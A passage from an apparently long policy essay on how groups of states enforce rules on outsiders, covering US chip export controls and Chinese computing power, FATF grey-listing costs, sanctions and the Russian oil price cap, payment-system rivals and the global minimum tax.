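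For a time, the United States also loosened its controls on China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, eased its review of some chip sales there, including sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though no longer the company's best. An independent laboratory has to test each shipment, and the customer has to screen remote users. The computing power exported cannot exceed 50% of what the seller ships to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

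### Renting what one cannot buy

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one in a foreign data centre. Such rentals amount to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a forecast in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the *South China Morning Post*. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

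On 19 November 2026, the United States introduced a rule that BIS (2026) says is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters and data centre operators need a licence for advanced chips if they know that the data centre will give companies with Chinese parents more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

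The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several linked sites. An operator also needs a licence to start renting out chips that it bought for something else. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, unless the buyer has an American parent company.

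Enforcement depends on what sellers know about their customers. A shell company can hide its Chinese owner, and computing work crosses borders without passing through customs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot find out how China uses foreign computing power unless providers have to identify their customers.

### What the controls have achieved

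Huawei, China's largest chip designer, remains far behind Nvidia. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch's estimates, that figure is only 6%.

Memory limits Huawei's output most. The table gives Epoch's breakdown of the chips that Huawei will make in 2026.

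| Chip | Number | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese-made |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled, or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips rely on foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as its entire domestic supply, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

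The gap is visible in data centres too. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

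These figures cover only what China can make and has built at home, but its companies can also use rented computing power and smuggled chips. The rented computing power alone, about a million H100-equivalents, exceeds a year of Huawei's production. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. That range is too wide to tell whether enforcement is improving.

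Huawei's chips can serve users at scale, but training models on them is harder because thousands of chips must work together for weeks. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open how close China is to training leading models entirely on its own hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

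Moonshot, another leading Chinese laboratory, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in November 2026 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). If the sources are right, the new rule could slow Moonshot considerably, while the earlier controls had much less effect because it could rent chips abroad.

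The difference in computing power has not produced an equally large difference in what the models can do. In July 2026 British and American government testers had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it fully broke through in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded in six or seven. Three months later Moonshot released a successor that scored 81% on a hacking test where K3 had scored 33%, according to The Next Web. The controls appear to have delayed Chinese developers by months rather than years, at least while they could still rent computing power.

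### Pushing the target to make its own

Withholding a product gives the target country a reason to make its own and frees its manufacturers from foreign competition at home. Huawei's production of AI chips will nearly double in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend and Kunpeng progress* describes an industry shaped by both American controls and growing pressure on Chinese companies to buy local chips. China was pursuing self-sufficiency before the controls, with a state chip fund by 2014 and targets set in 2015, but the controls made the effort more urgent.

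Huawei currently can't meet the demand for its chips, which casts doubt on the argument, made by supporters of selling chips to China, that competition from Nvidia would slow Huawei's growth. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company put off its sales abroad for this reason. As long as memory supply limits Huawei's output, losing some customers to Nvidia would hardly reduce it. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that importing three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, and on that basis the imports would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

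The argument for selling will become stronger once Huawei can make enough chips to need more customers. How soon that happens depends largely on the controls on chipmaking machines. Because Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, Epoch AI expects them to be unable to print circuits finer than about the 5-nanometre class until at least the end of the decade. Nvidia's suppliers should have moved well past that by 2028. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking circuits, but the first AI chip built this way is not due until 2030. Controls on a product encourage buyers to develop substitutes, so a supplier group should slow that down by withholding the tools for making the product at the same time or earlier.

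The target may also control something the group needs. In November 2025 the United States suspended, for a year, a rule that extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. In exchange, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). Before withholding supplies, a group should check which of its imports come from the target and stockpile them if it can.

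### Cutting off allies

Controls can also hurt friendly countries that rely on the same supplier. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American AI developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Reuters reported in *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Other reports suggested that someone had found a way round the models' safeguards, which exposed their ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem.

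Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut both models down for all its customers. Companies and public agencies in allied countries suddenly found that they could no longer use them. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Earlier controls had covered shipments of chips and transfers of model parameters, whereas these stopped people abroad from using models that ran in the United States.

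The government soon reversed course. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners use Mythos (Ruwitch and Simon 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). It lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned to foreign users the next day with tighter safeguards.

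The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, and the Europeans built their own system, Galileo, even though most of Europe was allied with the United States. Russia revived its system and China built a new one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

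Most countries would find advanced AI harder to duplicate, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a reserve. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. American controls that frighten allies could therefore push them toward China, the supplier Washington most wants them to avoid, although China could also stop releasing its models.

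A supplier group could treat its members better than the United States treated other countries when it acted alone in June. The nuclear group publishes its conditions and applies them to members and outsiders alike, so a government knows in advance what it must do to keep its supplies. Members could also promise one another notice before any cut-off. In an emergency, a standing exemption for members would work better, because notice would also warn hostile users. But the companies that supply the technology would need to be able to identify members' users before the emergency began. Anthropic could not do this in June, so an order aimed at foreigners cut off Americans as well.

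## Cutting outsiders off from finance and services

Every country that trades needs banks to handle its payments and insurers to cover its cargoes, while few need enrichment equipment or advanced chips. A club of the few states that host most of these banks and insurers can therefore put pressure on almost any country.

### How the Financial Action Task Force reaches non-members

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering. It later took on terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Its members, of which there are about 40, produce around 85% of the world's output. Its standard consists of 40 recommendations, which say, for example, that governments should prosecute money launderers, find out who really owns each company and make banks check who their customers are. FATF (2022) counted 206 jurisdictions that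 had committed to the recommendations, most of them through nine regional bodies that use the same standard.

Officials from other countries evaluate each jurisdiction in turn. As Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) explain in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a team of about five legal, financial and law enforcement experts studies the country's laws and records, then visits for about ten working days. At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members discuss the team's report in a plenary meeting and decide its final wording.

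FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists, which it updates every February, June and October. Countries on the grey list have agreed to a plan to fix them. Those on the black list have done too little or refused to cooperate. In October 2026 the black list consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). FATF asks all governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to have their banks check business with Myanmar more strictly.

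FATF had 22 jurisdictions on its *grey list* (2026) in June. It says that it does not call for stricter checks on them and that its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers.

A bank in a small country usually cannot pay a foreign supplier in dollars directly, so it keeps an account with a larger bank abroad, called a correspondent, which makes the payment for it. Correspondents rate countries by risk and typically update the ratings when the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes its lists. Screening software may then send a payment to an employee instead of processing it automatically, which makes the payment slower and much more expensive.

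Suppose a correspondent bank earns $150,000 a year from the account it holds for a bank in a small country. Routine checks cost $50,000 a year, and a one-in-2,000 chance each year of a $100 million fine for letting criminal money through adds an expected cost of $50,000. The correspondent expects to make $50,000 a year, so it keeps the account. If a grey-listing raises the cost of checks to $90,000 and doubles the chance of a fine, the correspondent expects to lose $40,000 a year and closes the account.

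The political scientist Julia Morse calls this market enforcement. It requires little of FATF's members, but they cannot control how much business the banks cut off. It also hits small, poor economies hardest, because their accounts earn banks too little to pay for the extra checks.

A listed country knows what it must do to get off the list. Bulgaria joined the grey list in October 2023. It then improved its register of company owners and its investigations of corruption and organised crime, and began supervising estate agents and currency exchanges. In June 2026 FATF provisionally judged Bulgaria's plan substantially complete and called for a visit to confirm it. FATF removed Bulgaria that October, along with Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) report in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that FATF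 put Vietnam on notice for slow progress, and that Haiti, on the list since 2021, has missed all its deadlines.

### How much a grey-listing costs

The best-known estimate comes from an International Monetary Fund paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), which found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was put on the grey list. Both inflows and GDP are quarterly, so a country that produces $40 billion a year, or $10 billion a quarter, would lose $760 million of inflows in a quarter.

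Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, estimate the fall in banking and capital inflows at between 1.3% and 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion, that would be $130 million to $260 million.

Both teams chose their control variables with a procedure that searches a long list of candidates for those that predict either capital flows or grey-listing. Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 candidates. But their final sample had only 28 listed countries, and the quarters around a listing made up about 0.7% of the observations, so a few unusual cases could have had a large effect. Their estimate also rises from 4.8% when they include one quarter on each side of the listing to 8.2% when they include four.

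Lagarda and Verastegui's sample included 45 listed countries. They also controlled for anything that affected all countries in a given quarter, while Kida and Paetzold controlled only for what affected all countries in a given year. A worldwide shock in the same quarter as several listings could therefore have inflated Kida and Paetzold's IMF figure. The mix of countries explains less of the gap between the two estimates. Lagarda and Verastegui included more advanced economies, which lose less, but even among emerging and developing countries they found that capital inflows fell by only about 2.5%.

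They also tested whether publishing the list has its own effect, since banks may already know that a country is in trouble. Between the quarters just before and just after publication, banking inflows fell by 1.25% of quarterly GDP and capital inflows by 1.43%. When they reassigned the listings to other FATF meeting dates 500 times, the drops almost vanished. Banks therefore seem to react to the list as well as to the country's underlying problems.

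Studies that use annual data usually find smaller effects. *The FATF Greylisting Effect On Banking Sector Performance* tracked 98 grey-listed countries from 2000 to 2025 and found no significant change in foreign investment, exchange rates or domestic credit. But local banks lost fee income, which is consistent with losing correspondent accounts, and charged borrowers more for two years.

| Study | Data | Main result |
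|---|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold | Quarterly, 2000–2017, 28 listed countries | Capital inflows fall by 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Quarterly, mostly 2005–2022, 45 listed countries | Banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |
| *The FATF Greylisting Effect On Banking Sector Performance* | Annual, 2000–2025, 98 listed countries | Banks lose fee income, but foreign investment shows no significant change |

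These results are easier to reconcile if the fall is sharp but short. Kida and Paetzold's charts show inflows dropping at listing and then recovering, and annual figures would hide much of a brief drop. The smaller quarterly estimate is probably the better guide, because it uses more listings and holds up under several methods. Lagarda and Verastegui add a rise in capital outflows and put the total cost at about 1.1% of a year's GDP, still more than most of the tariffs in the climate models would cost a typical country.

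A country that leaves the list recovers only 40% to 70% of the financial flows it lost, depending on the kind of flow. Banking inflows, for example, fall by 1.25% of quarterly GDP at listing and rise by about 0.76% after delisting. Lagarda and Verastegui suggest that correspondent banks are slow to return because reopening a relationship has a fixed cost. This partial recovery gives a country a stronger reason to avoid the list but a weaker reason to reform once it is listed. A club could reduce this problem by helping delisted countries find correspondent banks again.

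### Whether crime and terrorism fell

Lagarda and Verastegui point out that none of these figures show that money laundering fell. Some of the missing money may have moved to cash couriers, informal transfer networks or cryptocurrencies. Kida and Paetzold looked for signs of this in the unexplained part of countries' international accounts, which rose slightly when countries were listed, but by much less than recorded inflows fell.

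Jessica Davis, a Canadian researcher on terrorist financing, studied for her doctorate whether countries suffered less terrorism after FATF listed them. She used data up to 2018 on attacks, deaths and injuries, and looked at terrorism three years after a listing because reforms take time. Her preliminary finding, reported in Insight Threat Intel's *Greylisted and Red Flags*, is that terrorism was still increasing by then. The result was statistically significant in seven of her eight models.

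This does not mean that listing causes terrorism, or even that it fails to reduce it. FATF lists countries because their controls are weak, and countries with weak controls often have weak police forces and armed conflicts, so they may suffer more attacks whether or not they are listed. The June 2026 list included Syria, Yemen, Haiti and South Sudan. Davis allowed for earlier attacks and the quality of regulation, which removes some of the bias, but FATF evaluators may also have anticipated problems that these variables miss.

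A fairer test would compare listed countries with ones that narrowly avoided listing. Lagarda and Verastegui looked for a sudden change in capital flows when listings were published, but that method would not work well for terrorism, because new laws take years to affect it. Terrorist attacks also often cost little, so even a real improvement in financial controls might prevent few of them.

Evidence on criminal money is older but more discouraging. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized less than 1% of it, probably around 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, later estimated that European authorities had permanently confiscated about 1% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014. FATF itself concluded in 2022 that countries recover "only a tiny fraction" of the proceeds of crime. It gave 97%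 of the 120 countries it had assessed a low or moderate rating for preventing money laundering and terrorist financing in the private sector.

These percentages are rough because estimates of the total amount laundered are little better than guesses. They also leave out crimes that people never committed because the money would have been hard to use. But if controls deterred many such crimes, laundering would probably have become difficult and expensive, and a seizure rate near 1% suggests that most criminals run little risk of losing their money.

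### Sanction coalitions and secondary sanctions

A sanctions coalition cuts outsiders off by direct order. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. They also had seven Russian banks cut off from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, as Kikuchi and Liu recount in *The Power of Non-Superpowers* (2024).

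Such orders bind the coalition's own companies and anyone who uses its territory or banks. Most dollar payments pass through an American bank, so the orders can apply even when neither the buyer nor the seller is American. But a company in a third country can still take over the business that coalition companies have given up, if it avoids the coalition's banks.

With secondary sanctions, a coalition threatens to penalise third parties for dealing with the target, even if the deal involves no coalition member. If a bank earns $20 million a year from customers in the target country and $2 billion from business that requires access to dollars, it will drop the customers in the target country. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran over the objections of its European allies. The EU forbade European companies to comply, but the French oil company Total left a large Iranian gas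 project that August because it depended on American banks and investors.

The threat is much weaker against companies that have no such business to lose. In 2012 the United States cut China's Bank of Kunlun off from its financial system for serving Iranian banks. Kunlun then became the main channel for payments between China and Iran, because it had nothing more to fear from the United States. Penalties can thus create specialised intermediaries like Kunlun, and a sanctioned country needs only a few of them.

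The EU used to reject secondary sanctions as an abuse of American power, but it now penalises foreign companies for similar reasons. On 16 November 2026 it sanctioned 101 companies and organisations and 12 people for supporting Russia's oil trade. According to FleetLeaks' *EU Sanctions Target Russian Energy Revenues, Shadow Fleet* (2026), the list includes buyers of Russian oil products in the United Arab Emirates, China, Seychelles and Oman. Such a buyer loses any assets it has in Europe and can no longer deal with European companies, but it loses very little if it has no European bank, insurer or customer.

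A coalition can also penalise the third party's government. In August 2025 the United States added 25 percentage points to its tariffs on many Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil.

### The price cap on Russian oil

In December 2022 the G7, the EU and Australia capped the price of Russian crude oil at $60 a barrel. They wanted to reduce Russia's oil income without removing the oil from the market. Russia was one of the world's largest exporters, and a sudden shortage would have raised prices for everyone, perhaps by enough to leave Russia no poorer. The EU and its partners stopped importing most Russian crude themselves, but their companies could still ship, insure and finance it for buyers elsewhere who paid no more than the cap. They added caps on diesel and other refined products in February 2023.

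The cap relied on the coalition's dominance of marine insurance. A tanker accident can cost billions of dollars, so ports and canals usually demand proof of cover. Twelve mutual insurers, known as the International Group of P&I Clubs and based mostly in coalition countries, cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Many tankers also belonged to Greek owners, who had to obey EU law.

An insurer does not usually know what a cargo sold for, so the coalition created a chain of declarations. Traders who knew the price had to keep the invoice, and shipowners and insurers collected signed statements that the price was within the cap. This made both compliance and lying easy. A seller could invoice the oil at $59 a barrel and charge $20 for transport that cost $8, which brought the true price of the oil to $71. In December 2023 the coalition began requiring a statement for each voyage and,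 on request, a breakdown of costs such as transport.

Russia also stopped using coalition services for much of its oil. Traders built a "shadow fleet" by buying hundreds of ageing tankers through companies with hidden owners, registering them in countries that supervise ships loosely, and insuring them with Russian or little-known companies.

The fleet limits how much the cap can cost Russia. Let M be the price that Russian oil would fetch without the cap, C the cap, and k the extra cost per barrel of using the shadow fleet. The exporter earns C on a coalition ship and M − k on a shadow ship, so it prefers the shadow ship whenever

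M − k > C.

Suppose the market price is $80 a barrel, the cap is $60 and using the shadow fleet adds $8 a barrel to the cost. Russia exported about 5.4 million barrels of crude and oil products a day by sea, according to the November edition of KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026). At that volume, each dollar off the price costs Russia about $2 billion a year. The table treats all the oil as crude.

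| Share carried by the shadow fleet | Average earned per barrel | Yearly loss compared with no cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 | $39 billion |
| Half | $66 | $28 billion |
| All | $72 | $16 billion |

Once the shadow fleet can carry all of Russia's oil, lowering the cap from $60 to $50 a barrel changes nothing, because no Russian oil travels on coalition ships. But raising k, the cost of shipping on the shadow fleet, by a dollar per barrel still costs Russia another $2 billion a year, or less if the buyer pays part of it.

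In 2025 the EU and Britain lowered the price cap on Russian crude to $47.60 a barrel and tied later changes to the market price, but the United States did not join them. The EU has also listed more than 690 tankers in Russia's shadow fleet, which may not enter its ports or use its companies' services, according to FleetLeaks' *EU Sanctions Target Russian Refineries, Shadow Fleet* (2026). The November sanctions also covered people and companies that own, manage or insure the ships, according to Schuler's *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions* (2026). Owners adapt by changing names, companies and flags. KSE Institute found that Equatorial Guinea has recently overtaken Oman as the fleet's third most common flag.

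Russia's fossil fuel income has nevertheless risen. In October 2026 the country earned €754 million a day, 14% more than in September and the most since December 2022, the month the cap began, according to Wickenden's *Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026). 24 ore's *Raporti i BE-së* (2026) describes a European Commission report that puts Russia's oil revenue at $102 billion for January to September, more than in the whole of 2025, so the monthly average was at least a third higher than the year before.

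The main cause was the war in Iran, which raised oil prices everywhere. Bloomberg's *Russia Oil Revenues Hit Five-Month High on Crude Rally, IEA Says* (2026) gives this explanation for October. In the example above, if the market price rose from $80 to $100, Russia would earn an extra $39 billion a year even if the cap and the shadow fleet still cost it $16 billion. Total revenue is therefore a poor measure of whether the cap works. The better measure is the discount on Russian oil compared with similar oil from elsewhere, minus the normal cost of the longer voyage to Asia.

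Even by that measure, the cap could do only modest damage once Russia had its own ships. It worked best in the first months, when Russia had few alternatives. The coalition might have achieved more by restricting the sale of old tankers before it announced the cap. Russia's fleet also creates a new danger, because poorly insured old tankers now pass close to European coasts.

### How often sanctions succeed

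The most widely quoted success rate for sanctions comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and their colleagues at the Peterson Institute, an economic research organisation in Washington. In 2007 they judged that sanctions had succeeded in 34% of 204 cases between 1914 and 2000. Sanctions succeeded about half the time when the states imposing them wanted a modest change of policy, and about a fifth of the time when they wanted to stop a military adventure. In the climate models, too, moderate demands lead to more compliance than ambitious ones.

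They scored each case from one to four on how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted, and from one to four on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a result of nine or more as a success. A case that scored three on both therefore counted as a success, although the target had conceded only part of what the sanctioning state wanted and other pressures had helped.

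The political scientist Robert Pape argued in 1997 that sanctions should get credit only if the target gave in to the main demand and no other explanation was more plausible. He accepted only five of the 40 successes in an earlier edition, which covered 115 cases. He argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, the target had never conceded in eight, six were not really economic sanctions, and three were unclear. This reduced the success rate from about 35% to 4%.

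Kimberly Elliott, one of the original researchers, replied that Pape's standard was too strict, because governments rarely use sanctions alone and may reasonably care whether the sanctions helped. The two disagree largely because Pape asked whether sanctions can replace force, while Elliott and her colleagues asked whether they are a useful part of a larger effort. Pape's question is usually the relevant one for someone designing a club, because the club's penalty has to work without military force.

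Newer datasets have not settled how often sanctions succeed. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions project covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, including threats that states never carried out. The success rate in its data depends heavily on whether negotiated settlements, in which both sides gave something up, count as successes. The Global Sanctions Data Base relies largely on official statements to determine whether sanctions met their aims, and governments have a reason to declare victory. In its data, success became more common until about 1995 and less common after that.

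Counting threats matters because the most effective sanctions may never be imposed. Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, argued in 2003 that a target that expects to give in will usually do so before the penalty starts, so the sanctions that states do impose involve unusually stubborn targets. The ozone treaty's trade ban, which members hardly ever had to use, would barely appear in a list of imposed sanctions. A success rate of 34% or even 4% for imposed sanctions may therefore understate what a credible threat can achieve, but it is a reasonable guide to how often sanctions work once the threat has failed.

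### Rival payment systems

Each time a country is excluded, others have a reason to prepare for being excluded themselves. Russia began building an alternative to SWIFT in 2014, when Western politicians first talked of cutting the country off. China launched its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) in 2015, and by June 2022 it had 1,341 participating banks. Kikuchi and Liu report that some of the Russian banks cut off from SWIFT started using CIPS.

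A payment system is a club good of the kind Buchanan described, except that it hardly ever gets crowded. If a system costs $100 million a year to run, a hundred banks would each pay $1 million, but 1,341 banks would each pay about $75,000. Every bank that joins because of sanctions therefore makes the system more attractive to banks that don't face sanctions.

Kikuchi and Liu model this effect. An established power offers a club good, a challenger then offers another, and smaller countries choose between them. The smaller countries prefer a club that suits their institutions and whose costs many others share. The established power can keep the challenger from forming a club, but only by compromising with countries close to it, so that too few are left for the challenger. The model is highly simplified. It lets a country belong to only one club, for example, whereas a real bank can use both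 SWIFT and CIPS. Still, it suggests that excessive use of exclusion might make a club less attractive, since a country that fears being cut off gets less value from membership.

CIPS is not yet a full substitute. The number of banks is a poor guide to how much money they send, and many CIPS transactions still use SWIFT messages. CIPS settles payments in yuan, and China restricts how freely people can move yuan abroad, so an exporter may prefer dollars that it can spend anywhere. The threat of losing access to dollars remained powerful even against Chinese banks. In December 2023, the United States threatened foreign banks that financed Russia's military industry, and large Chinese banks then reportedly turned away many Russian payments. Smaller banks with little dollar business took over some of these payments for higher fees, much as the shadow fleet replaced Greek tankers.

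The damage to the club's leverage probably builds up slowly and is hard to reverse, because a country that has built a payment system will not dismantle it when the sanctions end. A club should therefore save financial exclusion for rules that matter a great deal. It also helps if potential rivals have a stake in the rule. China, a FATF member, gains from a financial system that excludes criminals and terrorists, but it has no similar interest in sanctions on Russia.

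### Pain, laws and harm

Officials who defend financial penalties often point to the economic damage they cause. In November 2026 Maria Luís Albuquerque, the EU's commissioner for financial services, said that sanctions had cost Russia more than €1 trillion that it could have spent on the war. Such losses count as progress if the aim is to weaken the target, though it is hard to say what Russia would have earned and spent without sanctions. KSE Institute's *Russia Chartbook* (2026) shows that the government's budget fell into a slight deficit in the autumn even as oil revenue surged, so higher oil income had not ended Russia's financial strain.

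A club that wants outsiders to follow a rule gains nothing from the harm it causes them. When a grey-listing stops a migrant worker from sending money home, blocking that payment does nothing to catch launderers. FATF asks governments not to disrupt remittances or humanitarian aid, but a correspondent bank that closes an account has no particular reason to make exceptions.

Changes in the law are a better sign that the pressure is working, and they are easy to count. The share of countries with satisfactory laws under FATF's standard rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But laws can change without much happening in practice. About half of the countries assessed had adequate laws for finding out who owns a company, but only 9% applied them with substantial success. Only one country in ten supervised banks and other businesses effectively. FATF complained that many countries were just ticking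 boxes. Its current round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on results, and FATF gives each country a list of key actions with deadlines (FATF 2026).

Even a country that completes every action may have as much crime as before, so a club needs to measure harm directly to find out whether it fell. For money laundering, one useful indicator would be the fee that professional launderers charge, which police can learn from informants and seized records. If controls are working, the fee should rise. Investigators could also track the share of known criminal proceeds that courts confiscate, which takes less guesswork than estimating the share of all proceeds.

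The club should decide what to do next based on whether the harm it wants to stop has fallen. If the penalty is hurting a country badly but its laws have not changed, the demand may be too strict, or the government may not believe that complying will end the penalty. If the laws have changed but the harm has not fallen, more pressure on the government is unlikely to help, because the problem lies with its police, its courts or the private actors they fail to control.

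## Dealing with outsiders who resist or had no vote

A government that faces a club's penalty may fight back instead of complying. The club can then enforce its rule and accept the retaliation, exempt the government, pay it to comply, or redesign the rule to depend less on that government. India has objected to the EU's carbon border charge for years, but the EU has gone ahead with it. The United States has had more success. In 2025 and 2026 it won an exemption from a global minimum tax and twice helped to delay a worldwide charge on ship emissions.

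### The global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 135 states agreed on rules, known as Pillar Two, to make large multinational companies pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. The rules cover groups with revenue above €750 million, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*.

Several countries may collect any missing tax, in a fixed order. Suppose an American group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Before deductions for payroll and property, it owes another €10 million. The low-tax country can collect this first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the group's home country can. If the home country also declines, the undertaxed profits rule lets other countries where the group operates collect the money and divide it according to the group's staff and property in each.

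A country that refuses to join therefore cannot protect its companies, because they still pay the tax and other governments keep the revenue. The United States objected that the rule applied extraterritorially to American groups, as Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026) explains. The White House declared in a memorandum of 20 January 2025 that American commitments under the deal had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted them.

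Congress then drafted a retaliatory tax, section 899 of a large budget bill. It would have raised American taxes on people, companies and governments from countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule. A&O Shearman's *Proposed section 899* compares the House and Senate versions. Both would have raised the tax rate by five percentage points at first and by five more each year, up to 20 points above the statutory rate in the House version and 15 points above the starting rate in the Senate's. Suppose a French company received $10 million a year in American dividends and paid 15% under a tax treaty. The Senate version would have raised its tax from $1.5 million to $2 million in the first year and $3 million in the third, even if the company had nothing to do with the minimum tax.

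On 26 June Republican leaders said they would drop section 899, after the Treasury announced an agreement with the G7, according to the accounting firm RSM US. Two days later the G7 (2025) published the terms, which would exempt groups with American parent companies from both the undertaxed profits rule and the home-country rule, on their domestic and foreign profits. The G7 called the removal of section 899 "crucial". Bruegel reports that the threat ended only when France and Germany accepted the American request.

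The 147 jurisdictions that now negotiate these rules adopted the exemption on 5 January 2026. Any country with a suitable minimum tax of its own can apply for it, but only the United States qualified at the time, according to the accounting network RSM. Changing the EU's tax directive would have required unanimity. The negotiators avoided this by calling the exemption a "safe harbour", which the directive already allowed.

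American groups still owe domestic top-up taxes where they earn their profits. By January 2026, 46 jurisdictions had such a tax, including most of those with low or no corporate tax. Amgen, GE Aerospace, Mastercard and other American companies paid extra tax abroad for 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Firms Likely to See Relief From Global Minimum Tax Dilemma* (2026). *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) notes that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls, despite earlier fears that companies would leave.

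The United States' own minimum tax on foreign profits is weaker than the global one. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency, puts the rate at 12.6% to 14% and points out that the tax exempts income from extracting oil and gas. The US tax also averages profits across countries. If an American group earns $100 million in a country with no tax and another $100 million in one that charges 28%, its average rate is 14% and it owes nothing more at home. Under the global rules, the group would owe $15 million on the untaxed $100 million. It now pays that only if the first country collects it.

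The exemption also gives that country less reason to collect the tax. Before, if it had waived the $15 million, another government would have taken it. Now a tax haven could save American investors money by waiving the tax. The system therefore relies more on havens than it did, though it may well hold, because a haven that repealed its tax would lose revenue from European groups, and the January package includes incentives to keep domestic top-up taxes.

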